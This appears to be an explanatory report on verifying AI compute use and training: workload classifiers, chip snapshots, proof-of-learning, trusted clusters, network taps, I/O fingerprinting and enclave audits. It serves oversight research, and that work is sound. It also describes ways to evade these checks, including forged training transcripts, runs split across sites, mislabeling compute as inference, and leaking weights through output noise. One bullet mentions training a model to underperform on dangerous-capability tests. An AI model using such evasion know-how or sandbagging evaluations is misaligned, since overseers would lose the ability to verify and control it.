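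Fine-tuning is training, but usually on a small scale. It took 195 GPU-hours in *It's All Training*, about 1% of the total. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a model with 9 billion parameters that needed about 240 GPU-hours of fine-tuning and 1,536 of reinforcement learning. A "training" label would be correct for these projects and for a frontier run using tens of millions of GPU-hours, so the label is of little use to a regulator without a count of GPU-hours.

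Most training at a large developer may not produce a released model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For Olmo 3, 82% of GPU-hours, excluding synthetic data, went to development work such as experiments and failed runs. Training that a classifier flags at one of these companies may well be an ordinary experiment.

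### How blurred labels distort a count

These overlaps matter most when a regulator uses labels to decide which operations count towards a compute threshold. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for its main training run and 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> to generate synthetic data for it. Under the European Commission's guidelines, both count, so the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>, above the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>. If the developer labeled the synthetic data generation as inference and excluded it, it would report only 8 × 10<sup>24</sup>.

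The size of this error depends on how much compute goes into post-training. The post-training specific to the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model took only about 8% as many GPU-hours as the base model and its post-training combined. By contrast, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) claims that post-training the company's coding model took more compute than pretraining the base model. For its later Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how much of the compute went to generation. But if reinforcement learning uses most of a project's compute, and generation uses most of that, an "inference" label could cover more than half of the compute used to make a model.

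Cursor built Composer 2.5 on a base model from another company, Moonshot. Records of Cursor's own computing would not show the base model's training run, even if every label were accurate.

A developer could prevent much of the confusion by declaring the purpose of its inference as well as the amount. The provider would then need separate categories for serving users, generating synthetic data, and generating answers during reinforcement learning. The provider can't check these purposes from one chip's readings, but it can look for connections between the inference and other jobs or outside users.

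### When the signs change

When a developer trains one model across several sites, a workload label may describe only one site's part of the training run. Each site can do many steps by itself and exchange results with the others only occasionally, rather than at every step as in an ordinary run. The chips within each site would still communicate heavily, so a classifier might well continue to recognize training there, but it would be much harder to tell that the sites were all training the same model.

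Scher and Thiergart worry that sites with around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Eight sites with 5,000 H100s each would take about 86 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations at 34% utilization. Each site would have a correct "training" label and a correct count of 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, but a regulator looking at only one site would underestimate the run by a factor of eight. Somebody would need to combine the sites' records to find the full size of the run, as with a run split among providers.

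New methods also change the signs a classifier relies on. For example, engineers are trying to remove the wasteful pauses in reinforcement learning by letting generation and updates overlap. If they succeed, a classifier that learned to recognize the pauses will miss the newer systems. A survey by Gholipour and colleagues includes 86 works, published between January 2024 and September 2026, that change the resources that generation uses during reinforcement learning. The signs can also change within a single run, because the answers get longer or shorter as the model learns.

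The telemetry classifier's success on unfamiliar Nvidia GPUs doesn't show that it would work on another manufacturer's chips. A new number format or a faster connection between chips could also change how power and memory use relate to the type of work.

A provider should rely on a classifier's error rates only for the hardware and methods used to test it. Before using it on a new kind of chip, the provider would have to collect new labeled readings, test the classifier on programs and customers absent from the training data, and measure errors separately for reinforcement learning, synthetic data and ordinary inference. If the error rates had changed, the provider would also have to choose the threshold again.

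Investigating flagged jobs reveals false alarms but not missed training. Suppose the classifier in the first example became outdated and detected only 5 of the 10 training jobs. If the provider inspected 100 of the 965 cleared jobs at random, it would have only about a 42% chance of finding any of the five missed jobs. It would notice the decline more reliably by regularly running known training jobs, provided they resembled the training that customers were actually doing.

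### What a label adds

The main argument for classification is that it saves work without exposing anyone's code. In the first example, the provider narrows 1,000 jobs to 40, and the 960 it sets aside contain on average only about 0.1 training jobs. Classification can also lower the estimate of the most compute a customer could have used for training. If a customer used 10<sup>26</sup> operations and 95% of them went to serving users, no training run on that hardware could have reached 10<sup>25</sup>. This works only if the provider can distinguish serving users from generating data for training.

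The argument against workload labels is that regulators care about what a model can do, what data it learned from and whether its developer tested it, and they can't learn any of this from the type of workload. Cursor made Composer 1 and Composer 1.5 from the same pretrained model but used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for the second. Both projects would receive the same labels, although Cursor says the newer model was substantially better at coding.

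Labels reveal especially little about safety tests, because testing a language model mostly involves having it answer questions, which the classifier would label as inference. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that tests consumed a larger share of compute during post-training, partly because reasoning models write long answers. A provider might notice a burst of inference between two stages of training, but it couldn't tell whether the questions concerned biological weapons or arithmetic, or whether the model passed.

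This objection rules out using labels to judge a model, but it doesn't rule out using them to choose which jobs to ask about. The false alarms and blurred categories are a more serious problem for that use. They are tolerable if a flag only prompts the regulator to ask a question, but not if it automatically leads to a penalty.

### Which rules a label can support

A label is most useful for checking reports. If a developer has to report every training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a provider can compare the report with its own operation count and labels, then ask about any disagreement. It doesn't matter much that three flags in four are wrong if most customers can resolve them quickly. The rule must state whether operations used to generate synthetic data, or to generate outputs during reinforcement learning, count toward the threshold. The provider should not exclude either just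 because the chips appeared to be doing inference.

A pause on training is harder to enforce with workload labels. If nearly everyone complied, there might be one violation among 1,000 jobs, and only about 3% of flagged jobs would be violations. Between rival states, each mistaken flag could lead to an accusation of breaking a treaty. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work from signs such as power use would probably be difficult against a well-resourced state, though temporary access to code would help. Inspectors could still use labels to decide where to look first, but they would need other evidence to establish a violation.

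A pause on frontier-scale training runs would be easier to check than one on all fine-tuning, because large runs involve many chips, and the most successful disguise was better suited to modifying an existing model. If the pause covered only updates to a model's weights, developers could use the time to generate synthetic data for their next training run. A classifier would correctly label that work as inference, so negotiators would have to decide in advance whether to allow it.

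When a rule limits a model's properties, a workload label can show only that a run covered by the rule may have taken place. Enforcing a ban on certain training data, a cap on a model's abilities or a duty to pass a safety test would require detailed verification.

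## Checking a computation by recording and re-running it

The most direct way to check what a developer trained is to repeat some of the training and compare the results. To make this possible, the developer has to keep a record of the run, including its data, its settings and the model's weights at various points. If the repeated parts match the record, an inspector can use the record to find out how many operations the run took, or whether the data included genetic sequences. Researchers call the party that makes a claim about its computation the prover, and the party that checks the claim the verifier. The prover might be a company and the verifier its government, or both might be states that have signed a treaty.

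### Snapshots, transcripts and inspections

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme for enforcing rules on large training runs. It assumes a developer who would like to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. The scheme has five steps:

1. **Chips take snapshots.** At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly halts the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. It also computes a hash of the copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the copy. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
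2. **The developer keeps a transcript.** This contains the training settings, the data in the order the model saw it, and checkpoints, which are full copies of the weights saved at intervals. At first the verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. **The verifier inspects a random sample of chips.** An inspector confirms each chip's serial number, reads its stored hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
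4. **The developer explains each snapshot.** It has to produce a transcript of training that leads to those weights, and the two sides check the transcript by re-running parts of it.
5. **The verifier applies the rules.** Once it accepts a transcript, it can test whether the run used too much compute, included forbidden data or produced a model with forbidden abilities.

A large model's weights don't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a portion of them. But that portion has millions or billions of numbers, which depend on the data and settings of the whole run. Shavit thinks it plausible that a developer would find it very hard to invent another legitimate run that ended in the same numbers.

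The verifier can catch a very large run by inspecting few chips. A run of about 10<sup>25</sup> operations would occupy 314 H100s for a year at full speed. If the developer owns 100,000 H100s, that is about 0.31% of them. If each chip records a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the chips in the run would have recorded at least one in the past 30 days. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance of holding evidence of the run, and the verifier needs 771 inspections a year for a 90% chance of finding such a chip.

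| Size of run (operations) | Inspections a year if the developer has 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 243 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> | too few chips for a one-year run | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to runs that continue to twice the size in the left-hand column. A snapshot from before the run crossed the legal limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. To catch runs soon after they cross the limit, the verifier would have to base its calculation on a smaller size and inspect more chips.

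Shavit also estimated the staff needed to monitor the whole world for runs of 10<sup>25</sup> operations. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, monitoring would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector could check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The rate per inspector is a guess, since nobody has run such inspections.

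The scheme depends on several assumptions. The verifier has to know who owns every relevant chip, or a developer could train on chips that never enter the sample. Shavit thought governments could build a directory of chip owners because fewer than two dozen factories could make suitable chips in 2023. Every chip must run genuine firmware, and tampering must leave marks that an inspector can find. The scheme also assumes that dangerous models will continue to need large training runs on data-center chips.

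Two of these conditions were already in doubt when Shavit wrote. Hundreds of thousands of chips had been sold, many without the necessary security features. The firmware also could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modeling, so Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that a developer let the verifier monitor. The classifiers of 2026 might help distinguish training from other work, provided the developer can't interfere with their readings.

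Shavit's scheme also assumes that the verifier can recognize a false transcript, but the paper leaves open how to do this. Work on this problem started from an earlier method called proof-of-learning.

### Re-running part of a training run

Repeating an entire training run would take as much computation as the original. In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) suggested repeating only short segments. They were addressing ownership disputes rather than compute governance. If someone steals a model and claims to have trained it, the real owner needs a way to prove that it did the training.

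In this method, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals during training. It also records its settings, the data used at each step, and a hash of that data. It then encrypts the record, signs it and publishes it with a date. This commits the developer to one account of the training before it knows what the verifier will ask. The data can stay private until the verifier requests a particular part.

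The verifier first checks the initial weights. Developers normally set these to random numbers, and a statistical test can show whether they look random. Without this check, someone could start from a stolen model, train it a little further and present the result as a complete training run. If the developer started from an existing model, that model needs its own record.

Next, the verifier chooses pairs of neighboring checkpoints. For each pair, it loads the first checkpoint, repeats the training steps between the two with the recorded data, and measures the distance between its result and the second checkpoint. It accepts the segment if the distance is below a set tolerance. To save effort, Jia and colleagues had the verifier check the segments in which the weights changed the most.

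The method was tested on two image-recognition networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-50, each trained on 50,000 small pictures. The test of whether the initial weights looked random was very sensitive. The weights failed it after an average of seven training steps for ResNet-20 and one for ResNet-50.

### Why honest results differ

The verifier needs a tolerance because the same program can give slightly different results each time it runs. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, then does the same after adding the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

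AI accelerators round much more finely, but they add huge quantities of numbers in parallel. The order in which they add them can depend on the chip model, the software version and how many requests the chip handles together. During training, each step starts from the previous result, so small differences build up.

Jia and colleagues measured the difference between the original and repeated weights on a scale where 0 means identical weights and 1 means the distance between two models trained independently. Repeating one step produced a difference of about 0.001. Repeating the smaller network's whole run, with the same initial weights and the same data in the same order, produced a difference of 0.96, almost as large as between unrelated models. Even a verifier with unlimited computing power would therefore do better to check short segments from saved checkpoints than to repeat the whole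 run.

They also tried software settings that remove some of the randomness. These reduced the difference over a whole run to 0.57 for the smaller network but made training much slower and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. The settings didn't help with the larger network.

More recent work has mainly addressed inference, where errors have less time to build up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes two approaches. The first tolerates noise but measures it. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, then draws one at random. A verifier that knows the seed for the draw can repeat it and calculate how likely ordinary rounding differences would be to produce the token the prover reported. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a model with 30 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000,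 a dishonest operator could hide at most about 0.1 bits of information per token, compared with about 17 bits without checking.

The second approach removes the noise. A 2025 article from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and separate work by Naci Cankaya showed that inference can be bit-for-bit identical if the hardware, software and number of requests processed together stay the same. In April 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released software that gives identical results regardless of how many requests a chip processes together, and reported little loss of speed in a large commercial model. When results can be reproduced exactly, the verifier doesn't have to allow for small differences, and any mismatch means that something in the declaration is wrong.

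For a verifier to reproduce a computation exactly, the prover has to log details such as the software version, the random seeds and which requests it processed together. The verifier also needs the same type of chip, or software that imitates that chip exactly. An expert interviewed for *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warned that this imitation costs about 10,000 times as much as running the real chip.

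### What a matching result proves

A segment that passes the test shows that the recorded data and settings *could* have produced the recorded weights, but not that they did. Most of the problems with proof-of-learning come from this gap.

Part of the difficulty is that the tolerance must be larger than the error in an honest repetition and much smaller than the distance between two unrelated models, as *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that many sets of weights can fit within that tolerance. By 2023, according to Shavit, researchers had demonstrated false records that passed the original checks.

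The record is especially weak evidence of what data a model was trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how one set of data can replace another while leaving the changes to the weights almost the same. This may not matter much in a dispute over who owns a model, but it could let a developer subject to a rule on biological sequence data pass the test with a false list of training data.

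A developer hiding a violation is also a stronger opponent than a thief, because the developer has the true record to work from and might be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to conceal the violation. A thief lacks the original record and wants to produce a false one for less than honest training would cost.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) addressed this harder problem, which they called proof-of-training-data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives two conditions for a good record. It must be faithful, meaning that the declared work produces the declared result, and unique, meaning that nobody could in practice create such a record without doing the declared work. The verifier can test the first condition by re-running random segments. For the second, the verifier needs extra rules that exclude false records, and it remains unclear which rules would be enough.

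Shavit suggests a few such rules. The developer could generate its initial weights from a short seed using a publicly known method, which would leave little room to choose convenient ones. It could also commit to its data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know what weights a snapshot will contain. Committing to the data in advance is difficult with reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of its own data as it trains. The verifier could keep some of its tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that a developer has to commit to a record without knowing every test the verifier will run.

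Metering can also help. If an outside count shows that a developer's chips had almost no spare capacity, the developer can't have used much computation to produce a false record. The problem is then closer to the original one of catching a thief who wants to save effort.

### How many segments to check

When the verifier chooses segments at random, it can calculate its chance of finding a false one:

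*chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − share of false segments)<sup>number of checks</sup>*

If 1% of segments are false, each check has a 99% chance of missing them. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%, so the verifier has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment. If false segments are half as common, the verifier needs about twice as many checks for the same chance of finding one.

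| Share of false segments | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |

The rare cases may be the important ones, since a little fine-tuning can give a model dangerous abilities. If forbidden data appeared in 0.1% of a run's segments, 300 checks would probably miss all of it.

The amount of computation needed for checking depends on the length of the segments. Suppose the 90-day run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 38,000 H100s has 10,000 segments. Repeating 300 of them takes 3% of the original computation, or about 1,100 H100s for the same period. If false segments make up only 0.1% of the total, the verifier would have to repeat more than a quarter of the run. With 100,000 shorter segments, 300 checks would take about 110 H100s, but the developer would have to save ten times as many checkpoints,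 and Shavit notes that each one may take up terabytes.

*SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking deep learning experiments, reduces the storage needed. After each epoch (one pass through the training data), the researcher publishes a single hash that covers all of that epoch's checkpoints. A random number generated only after the hash is published determines which segments the verifier will check, and the researcher can delete the rest. A developer that goes through its data only once would need to publish hashes more often for this to save much space.

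Random selection also fixes a weakness in the original method, where anyone who knows that the verifier checks the largest changes can predict which segments will be checked. In *SciCheck*, the researcher can't know the selection before committing to the record. The system also compares the error in each repeated segment with how far the weights moved during it, so a segment in which the weights barely moved doesn't pass merely because both results are close to the starting point.

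The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If 1% of segments were false, 300 such checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one, but the chance would fall to 78% if each check detected a false segment only half the time. False alarms also accumulate. If rounding noise caused 1 in 1,000 honest segments to fail, an honest developer would have a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. The verifier could re-run a failed segment before accusing anyone, but that wouldn't help if the noise came from a lasting difference between its chips and the developer's.

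### A cluster that both sides trust

No developer would willingly give its weights and data to a rival state, or even to some regulators. Shavit therefore proposes that the two sides re-run segments on a "trusted cluster", a small group of chips disconnected from the outside world. The developer brings its data and checkpoints into the cluster, where a program confirms that they match the earlier hashes, repeats the selected segments and reports whether they passed, so the verifier never sees the data.

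Each side has to be sure the other can't cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the verifier supply and secure the machines, so that it can trust their results. The developer would control the surrounding building, watch the operators and limit how much information leaves, perhaps to a pass or fail. The developer might also have to block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave.

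The verifier would prefer to use chips from suppliers it trusts, but the results are easiest to reproduce on the type of chip that the developer used. That chip might contain a hidden function that gives false results if a hostile state designed it. The verifier could have the developer convert its code for a different chip and check that the results are roughly the same, but this check would again need a tolerance for differences.

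In 2024, Scher and Thiergart called mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". Protected areas on the developer's own chips might eventually serve the same purpose.

### Work that nobody declared

Re-running a transcript checks that a developer did the work it declared, but doesn't rule out undeclared work. A developer could hand over an accurate record of training one model, pass every check, and still train a second model on other chips.

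*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the whole problem into four questions:

- Did the developer really do the work it declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the developer do any undeclared work on chips that the verifier knows about?
- Does the developer have chips that the verifier doesn't know about?

Proof-of-learning addresses only the first question. Shavit's snapshots also address the third, because a chip in the scheme records whatever training it does and the developer has to explain every snapshot an inspector finds. A registry of chip-hours is another way to look for undeclared work. Answering the fourth question requires tracking chips from the factory onward, because records from a known cluster cannot reveal a hidden cluster.

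A developer will choose the violation it has the best chance of hiding, so even perfect checks on declared work are of little use if nobody looks for undeclared work. Small violations can also add up. If a rule limits the size of runs, a developer might do half of a forbidden run as undeclared work on a known cluster and the rest on hidden chips. Each check therefore needs a stricter limit than the rule itself.

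### Recording traffic inside a cluster

Network taps, devices that copy some of the data passing along a cable, could help check both declared and undeclared work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes using taps to record random samples of everything that enters or leaves the AI chips, including kernels, the small programs that tell a chip what to calculate. The verifier and the developer would both examine the taps beforehand to make sure they work and can't be used for spying.

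In a trusted cluster, the verifier would re-run some of the recorded kernels to confirm that they do what the developer says. This resembles proof-of-learning, but each check covers one small operation instead of a stretch of training, and the verifier has independent evidence of the inputs and outputs. The verifier would then compare the recorded traffic with the developer's declared code, looking for activity that the code doesn't explain. It could predict the traffic from the code or try to reconstruct the code from the traffic.

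Nobody yet knows how to do this comparison reliably. The taps are also difficult to build. Taps between individual chips would be the most informative, but data there moves at terabytes per second through hardware that is often proprietary or sealed together with the chip. Links between servers are about ten times slower and easier to reach, but taps there miss whatever happens inside a server. Even at that speed, a single tap would fill a one-terabyte disk within about 10 seconds, so it could keep only a small fraction of what it saw. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the developer also has to make the keys available inside the trusted cluster.

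### Fingerprinting what enters and leaves

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, from June 2026, proposes recording data only where it crosses the data center's boundary, which avoids much of this difficulty. The design is mainly for clusters that answer customers' questions. A Secure Gateway Device would hash every message in and out and send only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator would keep the messages.

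Later, the verifier would pick some hashes at random and ask the operator to send the original questions and answers behind them to a protected facility. The facility would run the model again and check that the new answers gave the same hashes. After enough successful checks, the verifier could be fairly confident that the cluster had been doing the declared work and had little capacity left for anything else.

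The device also has to prevent the operator from hiding information in the traffic. Network messages contain fields, such as port numbers, that a sender can choose fairly freely. The device would overwrite these with random values that the two sides generate jointly, so that neither can control them. It would also hold messages briefly and release them on a fixed schedule, because their timing can carry information too.

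Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because a passive optical splitter (a piece of glass that divides a beam of light) gives each side its own copy of what passes through the fiber. The operator can therefore confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. Each hash should cover at least about ten tokens, to stop the verifier from guessing short messages and checking the guesses against the hashes.

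Nobody has built the device, so there are no hardware measurements. The only measured speed comes from a Python simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A single link at the edge of a data center often carries 100 gigabits per second, more than 2,500 times as much, and the paper estimates that 100,000 GPUs would send out about 320 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built devices that clean up traffic at 100 gigabits per second, so the speed seems achievable. The delays are also design values rather than measurements. The paper considers holding messages for 10 milliseconds, and elsewhere for 10 to 100 milliseconds, while a model takes about 30 milliseconds to generate a token. Storage looks affordable, since a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need at most about 1,260 petabytes of disks a year, costing €22.5 million, which the paper puts at under 1% of the cost of the data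 center.

The largest gap comes from noise in AI outputs. At 0.1 bits per token, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak about 40 megabits per second through small variations in its answers, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The gap would close if the verifier could reproduce every answer exactly, so the device's value depends heavily on efforts to remove the noise.

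The device also doesn't observe the computation. An operator could still train a secret model inside the building, though it would struggle to get the model out. Hidden work with a very short result is harder to stop, because a yes-or-no answer takes only one bit to send. The design doesn't limit secret messages sent into the cluster, and it requires guards or sensors to ensure there is no other cable or radio link. Other systems have to re-run the work and check whether it was legal.

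### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* places re-running and network taps among six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that, if it worked fully, could answer all four questions about declared and undeclared work. States could use several layers at once, so that one might detect a violation that another missed.

| Layer | Source of evidence | Main weakness |
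|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record or sign what they ran | Existing chips may be insecure and hard to repair |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | No reliable way yet to match traffic to declared code |
| Analog sensors | Power readings give total use, and re-running checks the declared part | Imprecise, and needs a trusted cluster |
| Whistleblower programs | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know, and on their loyalty |
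| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies collect information without the other state's cooperation | Other countries may be unable to check it |

Shavit's snapshots belong to the first layer. Proof-of-learning belongs to the third, where power readings can reveal extra work that re-running would miss.

States could probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers solve the problems listed in the table. They could use the other three much sooner, because they already have experience with whistleblowers, interviews and spying. These methods also protect the technical layers, since a state would need skilled people to tamper with chips or falsify transcripts, and any of them might reveal it. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If AI systems take over more of the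 work of building models, fewer people will know enough to report a violation.

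## Checking a computation with protected hardware or cryptographic proof

Re-running a computation on a trusted cluster takes extra chips and a building that both sides guard. Protected hardware and cryptographic proof could each let a developer prove a single fact, such as a test score, while keeping its weights and data secret. The protected hardware is usually a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which should hide its contents even from the machine's owner.

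### Proving that a model took a safety test

Suppose a regulator wants to know how a developer's model scored on ToxicChat, a test that counts how often a model gives toxic answers to users' prompts. The developer won't hand over the weights. An auditor with its own unpublished questions would want to keep them from the developer, who could otherwise train the model to answer them well. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system for this situation:

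1. The enclave starts from a software image that anyone can inspect. As it starts, the hardware calculates hashes of its firmware and of the image. These hashes are the "measurement" of the loaded code, and changing one line of the software would change them.
2. The enclave creates a public key, which anybody can use to encrypt a message, and a matching private key that never leaves the enclave. The hardware signs a statement containing the measurement and the public key, using a secret key that belongs to the hardware's vendor.
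3. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and compare the measurement with that of the image they inspected. If everything matches, only that software should be able to read what they encrypt with the public key.
4. The developer encrypts and uploads the weights, and the auditor does the same with the test's code and questions.
5. The enclave decrypts everything, calculates hashes of the model and the test, and runs the test.
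6. The hardware signs a second statement, which ties the hashes to one overall score. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

The regulator sees only the score and the hashes. If it approved the test beforehand, it can recognize the test's hashes. The model's hash identifies the model without revealing anything useful about the weights.

Schnabl and colleagues ran this on Amazon's servers with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.0% and 1.7% when the same compressed model ran on two machines without enclaves. The scores differed because a language model chooses its words partly at random. With a pass mark of 2%, one of the three runs would have failed. A developer could repeat a test until it got a good score, and every score would have a valid signature. The log helps a little,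 because the enclave publishes its first statement before the test begins. An audit that started but never reported a score would therefore show up in the log, although the first statement doesn't identify the model.

Compression causes another difficulty, because a compressed model may behave differently from the full one. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed model and deploy the full one, since the system can sign a statement that the first is a compressed version of the second. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% right and the full one 58.9%, although they also handled different lengths of text. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities should be wary of testing the weaker version.

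### The slowdown on current chips

The prototype was very slow, but the enclave was not the main reason. It generated 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 2.04 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave, a loss of about 10%. A GPU running the uncompressed model managed 202. The enclaves couldn't use GPUs, so the model had to run on ordinary processors, at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The GPU cost $0.12, about 48 times less. (The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which is the ratio for ordinary processors without an enclave.)

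Recent Nvidia chips have a confidential-computing mode that extends the enclave to the GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found that this mode reduced the output of a single H100 by about a fifth. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight of the newer B200s, running each workload with the protection on and off to compare the results.

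| Hardware | Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Inference, Mistral-7B | 17.7% |
| One H100 | Inference, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 21.1% |
| One B200, software tuned | Inference | Under 1% |
| Four B200s, software tuned | Inference, 229 billion parameters | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s, software tuned | Inference, 229 billion parameters | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

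The low figures depend on the software. Standard inference programs lost 30–40% of their performance in some configurations. The protection hardly slows the arithmetic, but each command from the main processor to the GPU takes about 16 microseconds instead of 3.5, because the two have to encrypt it. In a simulated inference step with about 181 commands, this made the step 2.4 times slower. When Asad and Grunseid recorded the commands in advance and sent them as one package, the step was only 4% slower.

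Training slows down more because the chips exchange a lot of data and have to encrypt it. The largest model in the study had 397 billion parameters, but everything ran on one server. A frontier run sends data between thousands of servers, and the study didn't measure how much protecting that traffic would slow training. It also left out the time needed for attestation and didn't test whether the protection is secure. Both researchers work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in the results, so independent tests would be useful.

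A GPU in confidential computing mode turns off its detailed profiling tools, because they could reveal secrets about the workload. WAVE, which uses one of Nvidia's profilers to check claims about a model's size, would therefore probably not work on a protected GPU.

### When the operator owns the machine

Physical attacks have weakened some of these protections, so a verifier who doesn't control the site can't be sure that a valid signature means the enclave ran the test as claimed. Someone with physical access to the machine may have interfered with the enclave or obtained its signing key.

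As with telemetry, physical tampering matters most when the suspect owns the machines. A developer with its own data center can work on a chip for months in private, and a state could employ specialists to do the work. The verifier would then want evidence about the building as well as the chip, such as seals, cameras and unannounced inspections. It could also require the developer to run the most important tests at a site that both sides guard.

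The verifier can reject software with known flaws because the measurement shows which version was running. A software update may not fix a physical weakness, however. Schnabl and colleagues also suggest repeating a test on hardware from several vendors, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. But each additional vendor's hardware receives a copy of the weights and the questions, and breaking any one vendor's hardware would expose them.

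Everyone also has to trust the vendor. In the prototype, Amazon both designed the enclave and ran the servers. Rival states would have to worry about hidden functions in each other's chips. One possible remedy is to scan a finished chip and confirm that its layout matches a published design, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this as an unsolved problem.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

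*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware, called flexHEG, that should withstand a hostile state even when that state owns it. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funder, commissioned the report.

In this design, each AI accelerator sits in a sealed enclosure with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the accelerator pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect and encrypt them and sign statements about them. If someone tries to break into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys, including the one for signing. The circuit could also permanently disable the accelerator by blowing fuses inside it.

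A frontier training run uses thousands of accelerators, so the guarantee processors would have to combine their records. In the earlier example, 38,000 H100s perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, and each guarantee processor could sign a receipt for the 2.6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations its chip performed. The processors would also sign their messages to one another, and these signed messages could show which chips had worked on the same model. The processors could then add up the receipts and publish a single signed claim, such as "this model was trained with less than 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations", without revealing the exact total or anything else about the run. A developer could also show that no run on a given set of chips had exceeded a limit.

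The same hardware could enforce rules. A guarantee processor could halt a large training run unless the owner had a valid license or the model had passed a test. It could also disable the chip if the owner failed to install an update every three months or so. The owner might set these rules alone, or several governments might have to agree on them.

FlexHEGs were a proposal when the report appeared in April 2025. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version would work, but expected early ones to be less secure and to support only simpler rules. Confidential computing did not then cover workloads on several GPUs, but the B200 tests show that it now does, at least within one server. A flexHEG would still need a sealed enclosure and an open-source guarantee processor that rival states could both inspect.

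Petrie and colleagues discuss several problems that remain open:

- All parties would have to monitor the factories and supply chains that produce the enclosures and guarantee processors.
- A developer might train its model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. FlexHEGs might be able to show that no such training took place, but this is very hard to do without revealing private details of the training.
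- States would struggle to list every worrying ability in advance, so a signed test result might leave out an important one.
- If a military drone contained a flexHEG, another country would need assurance that nobody could replace it during a war.

The guarantee processor also has to determine what a program does, even if it was written to be hard to understand. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this as an open research problem for on-chip security. It groups flexHEGs with network taps because both observe what enters and leaves a chip. Engineers could add some devices of this kind to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need new hardware around the chip. Until that hardware was widespread, a developer could do a forbidden run on older accelerators, and the receipts from its newer ones would be accurate but would not reveal the run.

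### How a proof can be cheaper to check than to produce

A cryptographic proof doesn't depend on a special chip. It works because some calculations are much easier to check than to perform.

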